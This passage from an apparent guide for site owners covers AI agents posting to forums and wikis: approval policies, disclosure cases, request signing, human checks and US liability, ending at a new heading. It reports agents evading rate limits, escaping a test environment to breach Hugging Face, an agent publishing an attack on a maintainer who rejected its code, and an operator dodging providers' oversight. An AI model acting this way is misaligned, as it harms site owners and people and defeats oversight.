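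The FBI's limit failed because the agents could switch to another key as easily as they could switch forum accounts to get around a limit on each account. The student bore some of the risk, since the logs would show the student's key on requests the student never made. A publisher of statistics can give agents less reason to evade its limit by offering the whole dataset as one file, so that nobody needs hundreds of queries, but a forum has no equivalent for agents that only need somewhere to write.

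Site owners should still set limits but expect the agents to try neighbouring sites next. If a host like Leitner, with seven affected wikis on one server, protects only the wiki where someone noticed the flood, the agents can move to the other six. The host should repair and limit all seven on the same day.

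## Deciding which agents may post and checking who runs them

Some automated posters are welcome, such as programs that repair links on Wikipedia, publish new package versions on npm or post readings from a member's rain gauge to a weather forum. A site owner who wants to keep them needs a rule about which agents may post and a way to find out who runs each one.

### Ban them, approve them or admit them all

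A ban on agents is the easiest rule to write. It suits a site where no program does anything useful, and it lets a moderator delete an agent's posts without arguing about their quality. Whether it also gives the site's owner a legal claim depends on the law on terms of service. A ban is hard to enforce because the owner has to find the operators who ignore it. It also keeps out useful programs, such as one that posts rain gauge readings.

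Admitting only declared and approved agents takes more work, because someone has to read the applications and watch each agent's first posts. But the forum's owner then knows whom to contact when an agent misbehaves.

Admitting all agents makes sense on sites where automated posting is normal. Many developers publish to package registries through scripts, so a ban on automation would mostly block legitimate publishers. The registry's owner has to judge uploads by their content and number instead. Open sites with no written policy on agents also admit them all by default.

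An owner can mix these policies. The surveyor who runs the weather forum could let approved agents post in a section for instrument readings and ban them from the discussions.

### Wikipedia's two rules

The English-language Wikipedia has an approval system for bots that is older than AI agents. Its bot policy requires anyone who wants to run a bot to file a public request stating precisely what the bot will do and how fast. The applicant should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of task. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers, then usually allows a short trial. During the trial, the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. Other editors can comment before the group decides.

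An approved bot edits from its own account, with a name that shows it is a bot and a user page that identifies its operator. A completely new task usually needs a new request for approval. Any administrator may block an account that does automated work without approval.

The provision most worth copying is that "the bot operator is responsible for the repair of any damage". On DseWiki, a volunteer moderator had to repair the damage.

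Most AI agents would struggle to get this approval. The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling and grammar corrections, because nobody can foresee every case where a correction would be wrong. Yet judging context is an agent's main advantage over a script. An operator whose agent picks its own articles also can't state precisely what the agent will do.

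A second rule, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Volunteers adopted it on March 20, 2026. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Separate guidance covers translation from other Wikipedias. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change, and most supported it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do far more damage than a person using the same model.

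This rule applies equally to agents and to people who paste text from a chatbot, whether or not they disclose it. It is hard to enforce by reading the text alone. The guideline warns that some people write like language models, and calls for evidence beyond style before anyone punishes an editor.

Together, the two rules leave agents a small role. Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but "we would not let it edit directly" (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

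A small forum can vet agents without a committee. The surveyor could ask each operator for a name, a working email address, a description of the posts and a daily limit on them, then hold the agent's posts for approval during a two-week trial. Wikipedia's policy also suggests a stop page, which a bot checks before editing so that people other than its operator can switch it off. The page works only if the operator leaves the check in the code.

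### Four cases of disclosure

Disclosure can mean revealing that a program wrote a post or revealing who ran the program. Site operators often learn only one of these, or learn both too late.

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, but while the experiment was running the researchers did not reveal that the comments were AI-written or who was behind them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They posted 1,783 comments, and the version of the AI that tailored its arguments to each user changed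 minds most often, 18% of the time, The Decoder reports. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the poster, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, as they had planned. This gave the moderators an institution to complain to. The university opened an investigation and the researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). But the forum's members had already argued with invented people, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked.

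The Zurich accounts were not fully autonomous, because researchers reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). A check for a human at the keyboard would therefore have let the accounts through.

TomWikiAssist, the agent whose kill switch failed the second time, had no label at first, although it is usually described as openly labelled. The account began writing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting, and on March 6, 2026 the volunteers who check new articles flagged the writing as AI-generated. The Wikipedian reports that the agent only then stated that it ran on Claude through OpenClaw and added a notice to its user page. An editor blocked it for running without approval, two weeks before the new guideline.

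The admission confirmed that a program had written the articles. Editors still had no reason to lift the block, because the operator had never applied for approval. The notice also included a promise to "take responsibility" for accuracy, but that promise is worth little because nobody can hold the account to it.

Later the agent posted what it said was its operator's full name. Editors could not tell whether the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against exposing people's identities. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, an executive at a financial technology firm, eventually told 404 Media that he ran the agent and that Wikipedia had been missing important material. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the episode, so its indignant blog posts are poor evidence of how it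 would have acted unprompted.

If Jacobs had followed the bot policy, editors could have asked him directly. Under that policy, operators should not answer messages through the bot's account, but TomWikiAssist answered them at length from its own account and posted a conduct complaint against one of the editors. An undeclared account called HermeneuticMind caused less discussion. Editors reported it on March 19 for making AI-generated edits through residential proxies. It ignored warnings and later stopped editing, and editors then blocked it.

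The maintainers of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python, knew they were dealing with an agent but not who ran it. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a small code change on GitHub in February 2026, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to AI Weirdness, the agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name as a prejudiced gatekeeper.

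Shambaugh knew the contributor was an agent, so he could apply the project's rule that a person must be involved in new code. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* adds that the maintainers had reserved the task for beginners to learn from, and that teaching an agent that won't stay would waste the effort. But he had no one to ask to take down the agent's attack on him. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

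The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He apologised, said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and released the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down." He had let the agent run for six days after the attack. He had also switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which would have made it harder for any of them to notice the problem.

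His statement gave Shambaugh a plausible explanation, but Shambaugh still could not identify anyone to hold responsible. Nobody seems to know how common such attacks are. Matias (2026) was still asking in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

Moltbook, an agent forum that Meta bought in 2026, requires its members to be agents. Readers therefore expect machine-written posts and are less likely to mistake an agent for a person. But they can easily mistake human-directed posts for an agent's own, because people direct most of the content, as Gizmodo notes. In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database with about 1.5 million registered agents and only 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not check whether an "agent" was actually a program. Thousands of apparently separate agents agreeing with one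 another might therefore reflect the wishes of a few dozen people.

Harper acknowledges that Bulletin, the smaller message board for agents, has the same limit. It lets in anyone who holds a signing key and has no way to check whether the holder is a person or a program.

### How a site checks a signed request

In all of these cases, the site had to rely on the poster's own claim about who it was. Web Bot Auth is a proposed protocol that would let an agent operator use a name that others can't easily forge. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the procedure. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Google.

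The operator first creates two linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anybody check them but not make new ones. Suppose Brightwell, the hypothetical AI company, wants its agents to identify themselves to the weather forum:

1. Brightwell publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on its own web domain. It keeps the private key secret.
2. Before an agent sends a request, its software assembles a short text, *m*. This contains the forum's domain, the address of Brightwell's key file, a fingerprint of the key, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
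3. The software computes a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), and sends it with the request, along with a list of what it covers and the address of the key file.
4. The forum downloads the key file over an encrypted connection, finds the key with the matching fingerprint and rebuilds *m* from the request it received. It then computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the signature belongs to that key and that exact text.

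The forum can keep a copy of the key so it doesn't need to download the file each time. If the download fails and it has no copy, it can't tell whether the request is genuine. Meunier and Major recommend recording such a request as "unverified" rather than as a forgery, because Brightwell's server may be down.

A forum needs to require more than the protocol's basic signature, which covers the forum's domain but not the page or the text of the post. Anyone who obtains one signed request could attach its signature to a different post on the same forum until the signature expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. The draft leaves the text out by default because most automated traffic only fetches pages. The surveyor should therefore accept an agent's post only if the signature also covers the type of request, the page and a hash of the submitted text. On a wiki like DseWiki,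 where the web address could contain the text of an edit, the signature would have to cover the full address.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that whoever controls the web domain published the matching public key. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission for what it is trying to do.

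A signature's value depends on what the site already knows about the domain. A valid signature from a well-known company's domain is strong evidence that the request came from its systems, unless someone has stolen the key. If the agents on DseWiki had signed their edits this way, investigators would not have had to infer who ran them from usernames and rented addresses. But Ines, the hobbyist with the rainfall agent, could register a domain for a few dollars under an invented name, and her signature would be just as valid.

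The protocol is vulnerable to key theft because it has no way to cancel a key immediately. Brightwell can remove a stolen key from its file, but each site may keep accepting the key until it downloads the file again.

A signature usually doesn't identify the user either. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, because sites could use those keys to track them. If Brightwell runs agents for its customers, the agents may all sign with Brightwell's key. The surveyor would then learn which company to complain to, and the company would have to search its logs for the customer. If Ines runs the agent on her own computer, it doesn't sign with Brightwell's key.

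The protocol's main benefit is that a site can recognise a returning operator. An agent that has posted useful readings for a year has a history tied to its key file's address, and it keeps that history when the operator replaces the key. A blocked operator can switch to a new address, but starts there without a history.

Some sites will want to distinguish between several agents from one company, and Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adds a machine-readable card that lists an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. The operator fills in the card, so it proves little by itself, but the site owner can compare it with the logs. If the card lists ten requests an hour and the agent makes a thousand,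 the owner can easily justify blocking it.

### Adoption by late 2026

Web Bot Auth was still a draft in late 2026. The group in charge had planned to submit its technical specifications for approval by the end of April, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol. Meunier and Major note that the group's own version of the draft appeared on September 1 and expires on March 5, 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Drafts can change in ways that break existing software. An older format of this one is still in use, and sites may choose to accept it.

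Some companies already use these signatures. Cloudflare checks them for the sites it protects, though it supports only one signature algorithm and doesn't check the one-time numbers that can prevent reuse. It recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, which limits how long they can be reused. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses for customers, has signed its requests since 2025, but agents that a company runs in internal training or tests may not sign theirs.

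Programmers can already use free code in several languages, including Python and Ruby, according to IETF slides on the project. The owner of a twenty-year-old wiki would probably find it easier to put the site behind a service that checks signatures. Even then, most visitors would send unsigned requests, because ordinary browsers and most bots don't sign them.

### Checks that a poster is human

A site that bans agents might ask everyone to prove they are human. The oldest common test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, though it no longer is. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published figures for programs. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50–84% of the time, while programs took less than a second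 and were right 99.8% of the time.

Picture puzzles did not stay effective much longer. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer used adapted image-recognition software to solve every Google picture puzzle they attempted. General-purpose agents did worse. The company Roundtable tested three models in late 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of such puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. These models' successors are much more capable, so a site owner shouldn't count on agents failing. An operator whose agent gets stuck can pay a service whose workers solve puzzles for a few dollars per thousand.

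A phone check sends a code by text message. Operators can rent numbers to receive these codes. University of Cambridge researchers who track the market found an average price of about $0.26 per account in the United States in the year to July 2025. At that price, verifying all 3,700 names from DseWiki would have cost about $960, which would deter a hobbyist but not an AI company.

In a document check, the poster photographs an identity card and often their own face, and a contractor usually compares the two. Forging thousands of identity cards is much harder than renting phone numbers. But members may have good reason not to hand over such documents. In 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos.

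Personhood credentials are meant to keep the benefit of a document check without telling the site who someone is. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set two conditions: an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and sites can't trace its holder, even if they cooperate with the issuer. A government office, for example, might check Ines's passport once and put a credential on her phone. When the weather forum requires a credential, her phone sends cryptographic proof that it holds a valid one, without revealing which. It also produces a pseudonym that stays the same on that forum but is different on every other site. The surveyor could ban Ines permanently without knowing her name, and another site couldn't match her account there to her weather forum account.

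Ines could still let her agent use the credential. The credential limits how many accounts she can have, but not who writes the posts. If Reddit had allowed one account per credential, the Zurich researchers would have needed credentials from 34 people for their 34 accounts, which would have made the experiment harder without preventing it.

| Check | Cost to anonymity | People it may keep out | Proponents' reply |
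|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Small for a simple puzzle; larger if the service records how visitors behave | People with poor eyesight or old devices | Audio versions exist, and most visitors never see a puzzle |
| Phone code | Links the account to a number, often registered in the owner's name | People who share a phone or have none | The site can discard the number after the check |
| Identity document | Gives a name, face and date of birth to the site or its contractor | People without papers | The contractor can return only "yes" or "no" and delete the images |
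| Personhood credential | The issuer knows who has one, but sites don't | People whom no issuer accepts | Several issuers can accept different kinds of evidence |

Phone and document checks protect users' privacy only if companies delete the data they promise to delete. Storing a plain hash of a phone number is a poor substitute for deleting it, because a computer can hash every possible number and find the match. Personhood credentials offer better protection because the site never receives the user's identity, but they are hard to put into practice because they need issuers that millions of people trust and can reach. On a forum about debt or illness, a phone or document check could drive away the people the forum exists to help, so it would be hard to justify unless all milder measures had failed.

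Soon after the Zurich case, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would use outside services to confirm that users were human without learning their names. In March 2026, Reddit said it would label automated accounts and require proof of a human only from accounts that behaved suspiciously. One accepted method is a passkey, a login that the user's device releases after a fingerprint or PIN. This policy spares most users the check, but it works only if Reddit suspects the right accounts. A passkey also shows only that someone unlocked a device, which the Zurich researchers could have done.

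### When dishonest operators stay hidden

Approval forms, labels and signatures all rely on agent operators to identify themselves, and the operators who cause the most trouble have the least reason to. ForkLog reports that the editor who blocked TomWikiAssist considered Wikipedia lucky that the agent had been open, since others would prefer to hide. Norman (2026) wrote that policy documents "will only help those willing to be helped" in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a discussion about AI-written code sent to the map project OpenStreetMap. Meunier and Major accept this limit for their protocol, which they designed for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

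Supporters of identification reply that once a site knows its honest agents, it can treat unknown ones more strictly. But people don't sign their requests either, so the site would still have to tell them apart from unidentified agents. On the weather forum, the surveyor's detector flagged 95 of the 100 agents and 198 people. If 60 of the agents identified themselves, the detector would flag 38 of the other 40 and the same 198 people, so agents would make up 16% of the flagged accounts, down from 32%. Strict treatment of everyone unknown would therefore affect mostly people.

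The reply works much better for traffic that is probably automated anyway. Suppose 100 of the forum's accounts post from cloud providers' addresses, and they belong to the 60 declared agents, 30 hidden ones and 10 people on company networks. Blocking those addresses would shut out the 60 useful agents, but signatures would allow the surveyor to let them through and hold only the other 40 accounts' posts for approval. Three-quarters of those 40 accounts are hidden agents, and the ten people could still post once a moderator approved them. The rule would miss the last ten hidden agents, which use home connections.

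Operators also need a reason to declare their agents. If the surveyor bans every declared agent and misses most of the hidden ones, operators do better by hiding theirs. Letting declared agents post faster, or skip the approval queue after a good trial, would give operators privileges they could lose for misuse. A company that uses one domain for all its agents also risks its reputation on other sites if an agent misbehaves. A spammer can discard a domain after one flood of posts, so the surveyor should put agents from unfamiliar domains under the same limits as any new account.

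## Who is liable under United States law

A site owner can't sue an AI agent. Software can't own money or appear in court, so every claim has to name a person or an organisation. In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on another's behalf, and the person they act for is often liable for what they do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents.

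The difficulty is deciding which person is liable for an AI agent's actions. California law matters most for the 2026 incidents because OpenAI and the Wikimedia Foundation are both based there.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who was using Amazon's computers when an AI agent shopped in its store. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When the user gives the Assistant a task, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in the store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

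In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI agent, the Assistant, under California's anti-hacking law and the main federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A district judge called the case close but granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction. Smith (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, meaning a person or company, and the Assistant is neither. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity only exchanged data with the user's computer.

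Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be liable for the Assistant's actions because its servers directed them. This argument has some force, since a user who asks for batteries doesn't choose each click. But the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Judge Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, agreed with the ruling on legal and technical grounds.

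Users still face some risk after the ruling, because they now count as the ones doing the accessing. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the question as one that no earlier court had settled. The judges did not decide whether a company could access a site by controlling an agent more closely, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law. Later that month, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, so anyone relying on the ruling should check that it still stands.

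The court's reasoning fits Ines, the hobbyist whose agent visits the weather forum from her home computer. It helps OpenAI much less with DseWiki, because OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. No separate customer accessed the site, so by the court's logic OpenAI was the one using the tool. A commercial agent that browses from the seller's servers falls between these cases, because the customer sets the task but the seller's computers contact the site.

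### Whether open editing is permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers only access "without authorization" or beyond what the owner has authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. The Ninth Circuit applied this comparison to public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), concluding that collecting information a site shows to everybody probably isn't unauthorised access, even after the site has sent a letter demanding that the collection stop.

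A wiki that anyone can edit is open to writing as well as reading, so an unwelcome edit is probably authorised under the CFAA, at least until the owner does something to close the site. DseWiki's owner could argue that the agents saved their edits through a fault in the software, but this argument is weak because the agents used an unusual route to do something every visitor was allowed to do. The argument would be much stronger for RubyGems, where agents tried to use a flaw to steal passcodes that no visitor was meant to have.

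Deleting a post doesn't clearly withdraw permission to use a forum, because forums routinely delete posts by members who are still welcome. Blocking an account or address is clearer, and a letter to the operator is clearer still because it also proves that the operator knew. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit treated this continued access as unauthorised.

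Facebook required a login, though, and the judges in the LinkedIn case relied on that difference, so a letter or a block may not be enough on a fully open wiki. The safest course for the owner is to require a password for editing and also tell the operator in writing to stay away. DseWiki's moderator couldn't have written to anyone in June 2026, because nobody outside OpenAI knew who was running the agents. The wiki has required a password since September, and an agent that gets around it would give the owner a much better case.

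### The two hacking laws

Under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a site owner must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in loss within a year. The law covers nearly any computer connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communication.

An operator's intent is hard to prove when its agent chose the website. Agents on DseWiki wrote about getting around restrictions, but their messages don't show what anyone at OpenAI wanted. What the operator does after it learns of the posts is better evidence. On DseWiki, the main flood stopped the day after someone at an OpenAI address opened the wiki, which suggests that the company didn't want it to continue. Agents briefly returned in July, which is less favourable to OpenAI but could have been an oversight.

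A small site may be unable to meet the $5,000 loss requirement. Loss covers the reasonable cost of investigating and restoring a system, and income lost because of an interruption. The district judge in Amazon's case counted the hours that employees spent building tools to block Comet, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether those hours count. If DseWiki's moderator spent 40 hours on the clean-up and a court valued them at $50 each, the loss would be $2,000. It would reach $5,000 only at $125 an hour, and a court might not count unpaid work.

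Another part of the CFAA fits floods better, because it doesn't depend on access. It covers anyone who knowingly sends code or commands and, by doing so, intentionally causes damage without authorization. Damage includes making a system unavailable. But the site's owner has to prove that the defendant intended the damage. OpenAI apparently wanted answers to research questions, and an outage on the site that held the answers would have made them harder to get.

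California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is easier for site owners to use than the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It covers people who knowingly and without permission use or disrupt computer services, or cause someone else's computer to be accessed. The word "cause" seems to fit starting an agent. The CDAFA has no $5,000 minimum loss, and an owner who wins can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether anyone altered the system, even if the check finds no damage.

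Amazon argued that these differences should save its California claim. The judges disagreed because liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and they again found that it was the user. A company that starts its own agents can't argue that a user was responsible for the access, but it can still deny that it acted "knowingly" if it didn't know where the agents would go.

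An owner generally has two years to sue under the CFAA and three under the CDAFA, counted from the act or the discovery of the damage. Tracing an operator can take up months of that time.

### Trespass, contract and negligence

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which can include a server. The leading California case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. The state's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. The court did not count the time employees lost reading the emails or trying to block them as an injury to the computers.

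DseWiki would have trouble under this rule. A server can store thousands of short pages without slowing down, and the main harm was the evenings its moderator lost. RubyGems has a better argument, since the flood of packages led it to stop new sign-ups for four days, but it would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents sent the packages.

Site owners can also sue an operator for breach of their terms of service if the operator agreed to them. Clicking "I agree" while opening an account usually counts as agreement, but a link at the bottom of a page usually binds only visitors who knew about the terms or could hardly have missed them. Federal and state laws on electronic commerce allow software to make a contract that no human has reviewed, if the software's actions are legally attributable to the person it would bind. An agent that clicks "I agree" may therefore bind its operator, though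 courts have had little chance to apply this rule to AI agents.

Judge Smith pointed out that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms. A forum owner who wants to do the same should put the rule about agents on the registration page and require agreement before the first post. The terms could also make an operator pay the reasonable cost of cleaning up after an undeclared agent. A court would probably reject a fixed charge of $1,000 per post, because courts don't enforce charges meant to punish a breach rather than estimate the loss.

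A negligence claim doesn't require intent, so it seems well suited to an operator that didn't control where its agents went. The site owner must show that the operator owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. OpenAI's filter was apparently built on the assumption that fetching a page never changes a site, although many old wikis accept edits that way. An expert could reasonably call that assumption careless.

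The obstacle is the rule against recovering purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued after a leak drove thousands of residents out of the area and the businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court rejected the claims because the gas had not harmed the businesses' property or staff. A site owner's losses are mostly working hours and hosting bills, so a claim for them would likely fail for the same reason. The rule has an exception for parties with a special relationship, but a wiki has no such relationship with a company whose agents happen to find it. Corrupted data might count as damaged property, but the law on that is unsettled.

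### How the claims would apply to Wikimedia

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits to practice pages, failed attempts to compromise its note-taking tool Etherpad, and heavy traffic around the time of an outage. If it sued OpenAI over this activity, it would first have to prove that OpenAI ran the agents, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Wikimedia could demand OpenAI's logs if the case got past an early motion to dismiss. The table assumes that those logs confirm OpenAI ran the agents.

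| Claim | Strong | Weak | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Access, because OpenAI would have run the agents itself | Lack of authorization for reading public pages; information obtained through Etherpad, where the attempts failed | Whether OpenAI intended the access; whether the countable loss reached $5,000 |
| CFAA, causing damage | Impaired service, because many outside queries failed | Intent to cause an outage | How much of the outage OpenAI caused |
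| CDAFA | Lack of permission to use Etherpad as a relay; cost of checking the systems | Lack of permission for ordinary public queries | Whether OpenAI knew what the agents were doing |
| Trespass to chattels | Actual impairment of the query service | Impairment from a few practice edits | How much of the outage OpenAI caused |
| Breach of terms | Breaking the rule that bots need approval | Financial loss from practice edits | Whether the agents agreed to any terms |
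| Negligence | Foreseeability of harm from millions of automated requests | Duty to prevent purely economic loss | What precautions OpenAI took; how much harm it caused |

The best claim is probably the one under California's CDAFA over attempts to use Etherpad to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had permission to use Etherpad that way, and Wikimedia had to investigate whether the attempts had succeeded. Bot Mutiny quotes the foundation's complaint about the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity", and the CDAFA at least covers the cost of checking for damage. The sum might be modest, and the claim would still depend on what OpenAI knew.

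A claim for the outage could be worth more but would be harder to win. California courts ask whether the defendant was a substantial factor in causing the harm, so OpenAI could be liable without being the only cause. But if the service was already failing under other companies' scrapers, a little more traffic from OpenAI might have made no difference. Wikimedia reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024, and OpenAI's lawyers could use that figure to argue that many others were responsible.

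### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit about the breach on September 29. Its central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

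LASST sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge a business practice that breaks another law. It alleges that OpenAI broke the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing the access, without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants its legal fees and court orders against further unauthorised access, but no damages. One reason is that the Unfair Competition Law doesn't give private parties damages.

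LASST didn't own the computers, so it has to show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that was suing the insurer Aetna, provided that the staff time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not.

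LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The group alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later. If the dates are right, OpenAI will find it harder to say that the agents' conduct surprised it. But OpenAI could have known that a test had gone wrong without knowing that agents would enter Hugging Face. The company calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

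California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants in the same court on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state argues that this is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that many people share. Bonta also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

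Part of the case is about what OpenAI disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but made only 27 of them public. This claim may be easier to prove than a hacking claim, because the state would only need to compare the company's public statements with its records.

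OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Pointing to other labs is a poor defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people, but it could help the company argue that its precautions met the industry's normal standard.

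The state is asking the court to make the defendants end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and each pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total 80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000. That is less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its agents' past activity. The total would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every Californian who read a misleading statement.

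Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026. A win for either plaintiff probably wouldn't pay wiki owners directly, because the penalties go to public authorities and LASST isn't asking for damages. It could still help site owners by settling what a company must know about its agents to have acted "knowingly".

### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. An operator therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to cause the harm and nobody at the company did.

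LASST relies on this law, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It matters most where an operator would otherwise argue that nobody told its agents to visit a site. Brightwell, for example, couldn't avoid liability over the weather forum just by arguing that its model chose the forum without help from staff.

AB 316 bars the defense that the agent acted alone, but the site owner still has to prove every element of the claim. Brightwell could still argue that it could not have foreseen the posts, that something else caused the damage, or that another person was partly at fault. If the claim requires knowledge, as one under the CDAFA does, Brightwell could also argue that it didn't know what the agent was doing. AB 316 seems to allow that argument, but a court might have to separate it from the barred defense, and in a case about an agent left running overnight, both would rest on much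 the same evidence.

### Dividing responsibility between developer, operator and user

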